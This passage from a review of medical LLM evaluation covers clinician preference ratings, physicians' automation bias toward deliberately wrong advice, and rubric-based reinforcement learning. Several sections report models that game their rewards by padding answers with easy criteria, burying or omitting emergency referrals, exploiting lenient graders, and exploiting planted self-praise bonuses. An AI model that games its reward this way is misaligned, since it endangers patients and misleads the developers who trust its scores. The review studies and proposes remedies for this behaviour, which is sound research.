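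That drop is suggestive, but it rests on about a dozen models, and harder questions may lead to both longer answers and more errors. The failure rates in the analysis by length are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where no model has a harmlessness failure rate above 18.0%, so the two seem to count failures differently.

The ranking of whole models is much weaker evidence than the votes on individual pairs. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, in second place, failed in 7.2%. Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.6 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures they list for 12 models give a correlation close to zero. The models were also given different cases, and the models that can read images received more of the difficult ones.

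### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

Researchers have to know where the errors are to measure how often clinicians miss them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three cases.

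Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with ordinary advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so if the faulty advice lowered scores only in the other three, the drop there was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group did.

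The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. Other studies suggest that wrong advice itself does harm. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not prevent this.

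Physicians also miss errors when reviewing drafts, a task closer to what raters do. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. Yet 75% of the physicians thought the drafts were safe to use.

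Some trials find far less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), only 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%) became less accurate after pathologists saw the AI's suggestion. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also found that AI rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Physicians in that trial included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% of the time without it.

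These results are compatible with the others because the harm depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often clinicians then follow it. The lung model was wrong in only 120 readings (2.3%), so clinicians had few errors to accept, whereas in the Pakistan trial researchers inserted an error in half the cases for one group. For training data, how often clinicians follow wrong advice matters more, because developers want ratings on the cases where their model still makes mistakes.

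### Why competent clinicians approve wrong advice

The suspicion that raters reward style comes partly from earlier studies of general chatbots. Elhassan and colleagues cite several, including *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), as evidence that preference-based systems can favour long answers and answers that agree with the user. They warn that training on such choices could make a model more persuasive without making it more reliable.

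*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which 49 healthcare professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They rated the model's replies higher for empathy and readability, but their ratings for accuracy and relevance did not differ significantly. If asked only which reply was better, a rater might well have picked the model's for reasons unrelated to its medical content.

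Fluent, confident wording is the most commonly suggested cause, but direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, some German general-practice trainees said that fluent, plausible answers could be a source of bias, and three recalled cases where an answer had nearly swayed them too far. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The specialists in the infertility-care study preferred the model that made up more information. A direct test would give physicians the same wrong advice in confident and in hesitant wording.

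Clinicians can also prefer an answer because it looks thorough. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 choices from a website of the same name, where clinicians put their own questions to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of these choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy, and about a tenth references or up-to-date guidelines.

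Length alone doesn't explain this preference. Preferred replies had a median of 4,386 characters and rejected ones 3,804, but length was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for the model and for formatting such as bold text. Clinicians may value detail that helps them. But detail may also hide a gap, because a reader has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, makes this point about omissions in such notes. Answer C has the same fault because it leaves out the ambulance.

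Raters often work fast. Clinicians on MedArena spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of replies, which is little time to check a dose. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first, then with an AI's estimate two weeks later, and had a time limit on half the images. In about 7% of cases, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. The time limit didn't make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

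Time pressure also reduces the benefit of searching the medical literature. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions before and after a search. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure and by 10.3 points under high time pressure.

Most raters see neither the patient's chart nor what happened to the patient. Presumably this lets errors through, though none of these studies compared raters with and without the chart. Knowing the outcome may help less than expected. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

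The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately but kept trusting the labels. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. Because they treated fewer patients in the second group, they also saw fewer recoveries there, which seemed to confirm the label. The task is artificial, because real physicians would know more about the patients than a label.

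The last cause is clinicians judging advice outside their field. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of experience by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

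| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. Radiologists might stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often.

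### Separate safety questions and blinded review

The simplest remedy is to ask about safety separately, as MOOVE does. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that 58% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients were acceptable without editing, while 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited. A single question about overall quality would not have shown how many replies were unsafe. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 AI-written visit notes for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it might cause if left uncorrected. They did this alongside ordinary clinic work, but checked under 5% of the notes the software had drafted.

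Developers then have to use the clinicians' scores. Elhassan and colleagues reversed any vote in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and this changed the order of the models. This rule would reverse at most about 6% of votes at the rates in the 5,168 comparisons, and it doesn't change ties. Requiring a minimum safety score for an answer to count as preferred would also remove pairs in which both answers are dangerous. Neither rule catches errors that the clinician missed.

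Blinding raters to the author prevents them from favouring a particular company's model or a colleague. It can't remove the influence of style, and the votes in *Preferred, Not Safer* were all blinded. Blinding is also imperfect. In the test with GPT-3.5 and doctors' replies, participants correctly identified 73% of the model's messages, but only 50% of the doctors'. None of these studies had clinicians rate the same answers both blinded and unblinded, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

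### Checking against sources

Raters who see the sources behind an answer should be able to check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answers with citations. They judged whether the citations supported the AI's answers and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

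| Starting point | Better response | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Switch to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When most raters found that at least one citation supported the AI's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had written down their answers beforehand, so committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent this error.

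The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have read its citation more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. When clinicians rate answers, it would probably be safer to give them a guideline chosen by someone other than the model, but this experiment didn't test that.

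### Specialists, planted errors and warnings

The results by experience support sending each case to someone in the relevant field, but only indirectly, since the researchers varied raters' experience and not whether their field matched the case. Matching raters to cases is unlikely to be enough, because when Elhassan and colleagues repeated their analysis within single specialties, surface features still predicted choices at least as well as safety scores did. The gap was wider in surgery and urology than overall.

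Planted errors show what share of errors a rater misses. Suppose a physician misses two-thirds of the planted errors, as the average participant did in Biro and colleagues' study, and reports errors in 5 of 100 real answers. If the reports are all correct and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, about 15 of the 100 answers are wrong. The same check can identify raters who need more time, or fields in which nobody on the panel is reliable. It also provides known cases for estimating raters' error rates, which the Dawid–Skene method otherwise infers from agreement between raters. The experiments used planted errors to study physicians, but did not test whether training on ratings collected with such checks produces a better model.

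A warning beside the advice can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians and six cases. In three of the cases, the advice from ChatGPT-5.1 contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light and a score based on the average judgement of three other models. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

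This is the only one of these remedies that a randomised trial has tested against planted errors. But a clinician who has seen three models' assessments no longer gives an independent opinion, which is a problem when the aim is to collect ratings. Showing the warning only after the clinician has recorded a first judgement would avoid this.

### What preference remains useful for

Clinicians are the intended readers of much of this advice, so their preference is direct evidence of whether they find it clear and relevant. A rubric for the right tone in a message about a terminal diagnosis would be hard to write, but a doctor can usually tell which of two drafts is kinder. On MedArena, presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons clinicians gave for their preferences when the task was communicating with patients. The site also collects clinicians' real questions, only a third of which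 resemble the factual questions in standard medical tests.

Clinicians also catch some factual errors when choosing between replies. Several MedArena users rejected a reply because it cited a paper that didn't exist or described something that was not in the image. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may favour answers that are persuasive but wrong.

Clinicians' preferences are therefore most useful for comparing answers that have already passed a separate check for accuracy and harm. If answers A and B would both get the man with chest pain to hospital in time, a clinician's choice between them is a good guide to which one the man is more likely to understand and follow. The pair should be left out of the training data if both answers would leave him at home.

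## Experiments in which training raised the score and worsened the advice

Clinicians sometimes approve dangerous advice, but training can also make advice worse even when every criterion in the reward is sensible. A rubric score adds up points, so an answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost points by meeting minor ones. In several experiments, models trained on such scores met more criteria but gave worse advice.

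### Regaining the points for a missed emergency

The earlier rubric for the man with chest pain had five criteria, but the rubrics developers train on often have 20 to 30, many of them about minor matters. The version below adds five easy criteria and compares answer A, which tells him to call an ambulance, with a new answer E, a long, accurate guide to heartburn. Answer E mentions that such pain can come from the heart and lists warning signs, but never tells him to get help.

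| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Says the pain could come from his heart | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Asks about or lists warning signs | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Advises waiting to see whether the pain settles | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how antacids work | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Names foods that often cause heartburn | +4 | 0 | +4 |
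| Suggests a diary of symptoms | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Recommends a blood pressure check | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Score out of 43 | | 23 (0.53) | 29 (0.67) |

Answer E avoids the penalty because it doesn't advise him to wait. If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, training would make E more likely and A less likely.

Averaged over many answers, and leaving aside any limits on the score, the reward is

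$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the model's answer meets it. Suppose the model calls for an ambulance in half of such cases. Raising that to 60% would add 10 × 0.1/43, or 0.023, and would take better clinical judgement. Adding a sentence about a symptom diary to every answer would add up to 0.070 and take none. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument, and its authors note that it describes an incentive and doesn't prove that training will follow it.

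In this example, A would win only if the ambulance criterion were worth more than 16 points, and each additional easy criterion would raise that threshold.

### Graders that give credit too easily

A model can also gain points for criteria it hasn't met if the grader makes mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on 12,519 medical questions, using rubrics written by language models. The two runs differed only in the grader. To compare the graders, they used a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that had no influence on training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

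Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly started to credit. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

$$\text{rejected share}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the grader credits it now but did not at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. This share rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

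Some rejections would occur without reward hacking, because a criterion that has just gone from unmet to met is often borderline. The rise in the rejection rate is stronger evidence of reward hacking, especially because the panel's score for the model levelled off while the weak grader's score kept climbing. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

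The effect also appeared on HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak grader raised the score to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, but further training lowered it to 0.277 by step 450, still above the untrained model's score. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. The criteria came from these runs and two others on science questions. The examples here apply the three kinds to the man with chest pain.

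- In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. An answer might tell him to call an ambulance but omit the warning about driving, although the criterion requires both.
- In 34.6%, it treated something implied as stated. The criterion might require a reason for not driving, and the grader supplies the reason itself.
- In 29.4%, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting "speak to a doctor" in place of an ambulance.

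The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A better grader therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the weak grader's macro F1 was 76.3 and the strong grader's was 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong grader, so it is unclear which is right when the strong grader and the panel disagree.

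Loose matching has also distorted training for diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case because this raised their scores, and a grader that favoured diagnoses vague enough to fit many diseases. To discourage vague answers, the researchers penalised any diagnosis that also matched most of the wrong diagnoses considered in the original case report.

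### Criteria that leave out what matters

Better grading doesn't help if the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

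| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers suggest that the scoring criteria caused this. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for correctness and omission fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length. For a given question, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false statements, but not a higher proportion of them.

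The size of the drop in overall quality depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told them to count false claims and to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training produced. Safety, which matters most for the man with chest pain, hardly changed.

The drop was also much smaller on HealthBench conversations, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The conversations themselves must account for the difference, because the trained model was the same and the judges saw no criteria. The researchers link the weaker pattern on HealthBench to its better balance of criteria, but that can't explain these ratings.

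### Higher coverage and lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the clearest medical result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the usual sum of criteria, again with model-written rubrics. They then measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's small set of general criteria that several physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training used neither set of criteria, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

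Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In newly trained copies of the model, most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion requires that the answer not bury the emergency referral in text that could distract the parent from seeking care. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to the emergency number.

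The researchers also showed that the incentive existed before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1.1, so the effects of the needless test and the deletion were no larger than noise.

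### Length, grader and data

The most obvious possible cause is the length of the answers. The researchers halved the maximum length during training, which made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, at 27.1. This control is limited because the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. Runs with some of the alternative rewards described below give better evidence that length isn't the whole cause, because they produced answers of around 10,000 characters that still scored well above 27.

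Appropriateness fell under all three graders, by 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 by GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 by a model from the same family as the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less well than physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on macro F1), and the gap is widest for criteria about complex responses. We can therefore be more confident that appropriateness fell than that it fell by 28 points. Two graders that compared answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

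To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on example answers released with the rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the data was not the problem. The fine-tuned model also matched the best reward-trained model on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which weakens the case for training by reward. Gunjal and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues, had found that learning from examples worked worse than learning from criteria. The quality of the examples may explain the difference, since each one here was the best of six attempts. However, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%.

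Two further changes to training failed to help. The first, which tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed points for formatting and penalised needless tests, left appropriateness at 25.3. The second, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little.

### Grouped criteria with failure clauses

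The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, is to stop awarding points for isolated criteria. Before training starts, a language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the likely causes. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies everything in the group:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

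$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their combined weight, ignoring minus signs. $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. A single zero makes the whole product zero. Here is one way to group the chest-pain criteria.

| Group | Points | Answer A | Answer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care: ambulance, possible heart cause, no driving, no advice to wait | 28 | 28 | 0 |
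| Background: warning signs, antacids, foods, diary, blood pressure | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Plain language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score out of 51 | | 31 (0.61) | 23 (0.45) |

Answer A now scores highest because E no longer gets points for mentioning the heart without advising an ambulance. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points regardless of the rest of the answer. If the background group's clause applies whenever self-care advice could delay urgent care, E's score drops to 0.06.

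The result depends heavily on the grouping. If the language model had put warning signs in the emergency group, A would have failed that group for omitting them and scored 0.06. E would then have scored 0.35 without a failure clause.

Points from different groups are still added together, so an answer can make up for a missed emergency with points from other groups. In one of the study's examples, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Recognising the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, while listing possible causes is worth 118. An answer that misses the emergency but passes the other three groups scores 0.75.

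The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs for each reward.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
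| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric beats the sum on both measures, but it recovers less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, and its answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues had already tested, does just as well and needs no grouping. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the overall mark did slightly better, at 47.6 against 45.8 for ProRubric, 29.5 for the sum and 62.5 for the untrained model.

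The researchers attribute the problem to the sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing criteria, but the researchers' results suggest that both contribute. Under the sum, adding one criterion, which requires the answer to be direct, stay on the question and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping the original criteria instead raised it to 34.9. Using ProRubric with the extra criterion raised it to 43.1. The extra criterion closely resembles what the test measures, which makes the gain easy to achieve, but a developer could add it to any rubric.

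*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead links criteria by recording which ones depend on others. For instance, an answer could get credit for "tells him not to drive" only if it also sent him to hospital. This is more precise than grouping, but a person or a model has to map the dependencies for every question.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

A sum of criteria measures how much of the desired content an answer includes, which is called recall. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

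$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

With $\beta=1$, this is the F1 score, which is low if either precision or recall is low. An answer with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.30, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.50.

To decide whether a sentence is necessary, a grader first finds which criteria the sentence helps to meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If four sentences all tell the man to call an ambulance, each gets a quarter of a unit. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary.

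The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on medical test questions. GPT-5.4 judged which answers were better, without seeing a rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Sum of criteria | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Sum plus criteria on necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
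| Grader's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision and recall | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

On HealthBench, the model trained with the sum won 7.1% of comparisons against the untrained model, while the model trained with the new reward won 74.1%, with almost no change in recall. This is the largest gain of any remedy here. The judge followed the same instructions as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which favour short and accurate answers, but the gain held up under a second set of instructions.

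The method counts a sentence as necessary if it helps to meet any criterion, even a trivial one, which is a problem in emergencies. If every sentence in answers A and E is correct and addresses a criterion, both have a precision of 1, and E scores 0.81 while A scores 0.70. The reward removes repetition and irrelevant padding, but E's advice on food and symptom diaries would still make up for the missing advice to call an ambulance. Grouping addresses that problem more directly, and developers could combine the two methods.

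### Refusing credit for absent content

Most of the training rubrics so far came from language models, but the same problem appeared in one experiment that used physicians' criteria. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the physician-written criteria from HealthBench. The training score rose while the score from a panel of stronger models fell.

They found that graders often gave answers credit for things they did not contain. For example, one criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the grader marked it as met even though the answer only mentioned that guidelines vary by region.

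To measure this, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only general statements were deleted, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, therefore gave credit only 11 percentage points less often when the required content was removed than when general statements were.

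To fix this, their grader gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earns 0.1. The full method also revises unclear criteria during training, gives more weight to frequent errors, and rewards answers from which a second model can recover the important facts.

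On HealthBench Hard, a 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy score of 10.56 with ordinary GRPO and 13.02 with the full method. Removing the checks on content and evidence lowered the score by 1.22 points, about half the gain. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, scored 13.28 without any of these additions, though the full method did better on the two other models tested. Each setting had only one training run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The deletion test is the more useful result because a developer can run it on any grader before training begins.

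### Detecting the problem during training

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking starts, which makes it hard to test methods for detecting it. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a flaw in the grader. They added a 0.5 bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, blessings or self-praise, and separately tracked the reward without the bonus.

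On HealthBench, the model began to exploit the bonus for blessings at about step 68, for certain words at step 91 and for self-praise at step 460. It first exploited the features that tended to accompany good answers early in training. This is a concern for medicine, where a warm tone often accompanies good advice. The self-praise bonus did the most damage. The model scored 36.1 after training with it, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

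The researchers then built an agent that compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut and searches for the step where it took hold. In six runs it was off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents also found the problem in every run but were less precise, while monitors that examined each step on its own missed it in three of the six. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The tests also planted only one flaw at a time in the grader, whereas real graders have many at once.

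Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other model. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the same time as the panel's score peaked, so that is a reasonable point to stop training. But the signal can't detect an incomplete rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking to the end of training, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model.

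*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent the late decline by hiding a random 30% or 50% of the criteria during training, so the model can't rely on any particular one. This reduced reward hacking, but the peak score was no higher than with ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training at its peak might therefore work equally well.

### From small models to frontier systems

The medical policies in these experiments had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Within that range, larger models were not obviously less prone to giving worse advice after training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 33 points of appropriateness and the smaller one lost 28.

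Frontier models may do better, because the incentive to collect easy points is strongest when the important decision is difficult, and a leading model will usually recognise a possible heart attack. It can then earn the points for recommending an ambulance as well as the easy ones. But it would still gain points by adding unnecessary material, and the man might have to read two pages before finding the advice that matters.

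Large developers can also afford better graders, which should reduce false credit but won't supply missing criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards even with a cheap grader. Both positions can be right, depending on the type of error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but a model can learn to exploit a grader that consistently accepts vague statements.

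Developers can also mix rubric scores with questions that have a known right answer. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports that training was stable with this combination. The researchers checked the training grader against a doctor's labels on 200 criterion judgements, and they regraded the model's answers with other models. They acknowledge that these checks don't fully rule out bias in the reward. Advice can also get worse while the reward is stable, since the reward rose smoothly in several of the failures above.

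OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the company measures progress with physician-written rubrics, including HealthBench. A rise in such scores is weak evidence of better advice, even when developers use them only for testing. The model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also improved on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria as its answers became less appropriate. For stronger evidence, a developer would need to report scores on the general physician-agreed criteria separately and compare each new model with its predecessor without using a rubric.

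Clinicians should make some of those comparisons. In both main studies, language models judged the trained answers, and no patient acted on them. Clinicians should also score safety separately, as they do on MOOVE, because they tend to prefer longer answers.

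## Trials and user feedback from systems in clinical use

Once clinicians use a system with real patients, researchers can record both the patients' outcomes and the clinicians' opinions of its advice. The most detailed evidence is on AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In two large studies, physicians judged care to be better with the tool, but neither study found a significant improvement in patients' health.

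### AI Consult in Nairobi

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients. AI Consult runs in the background while the officers type. Each time an officer finishes part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that must be acknowledged by the officer, who still makes the decision.

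*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares 20,589 visits to officers who had the tool with 18,990 visits to officers who did not, across 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool.

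The table covers the last seven weeks, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
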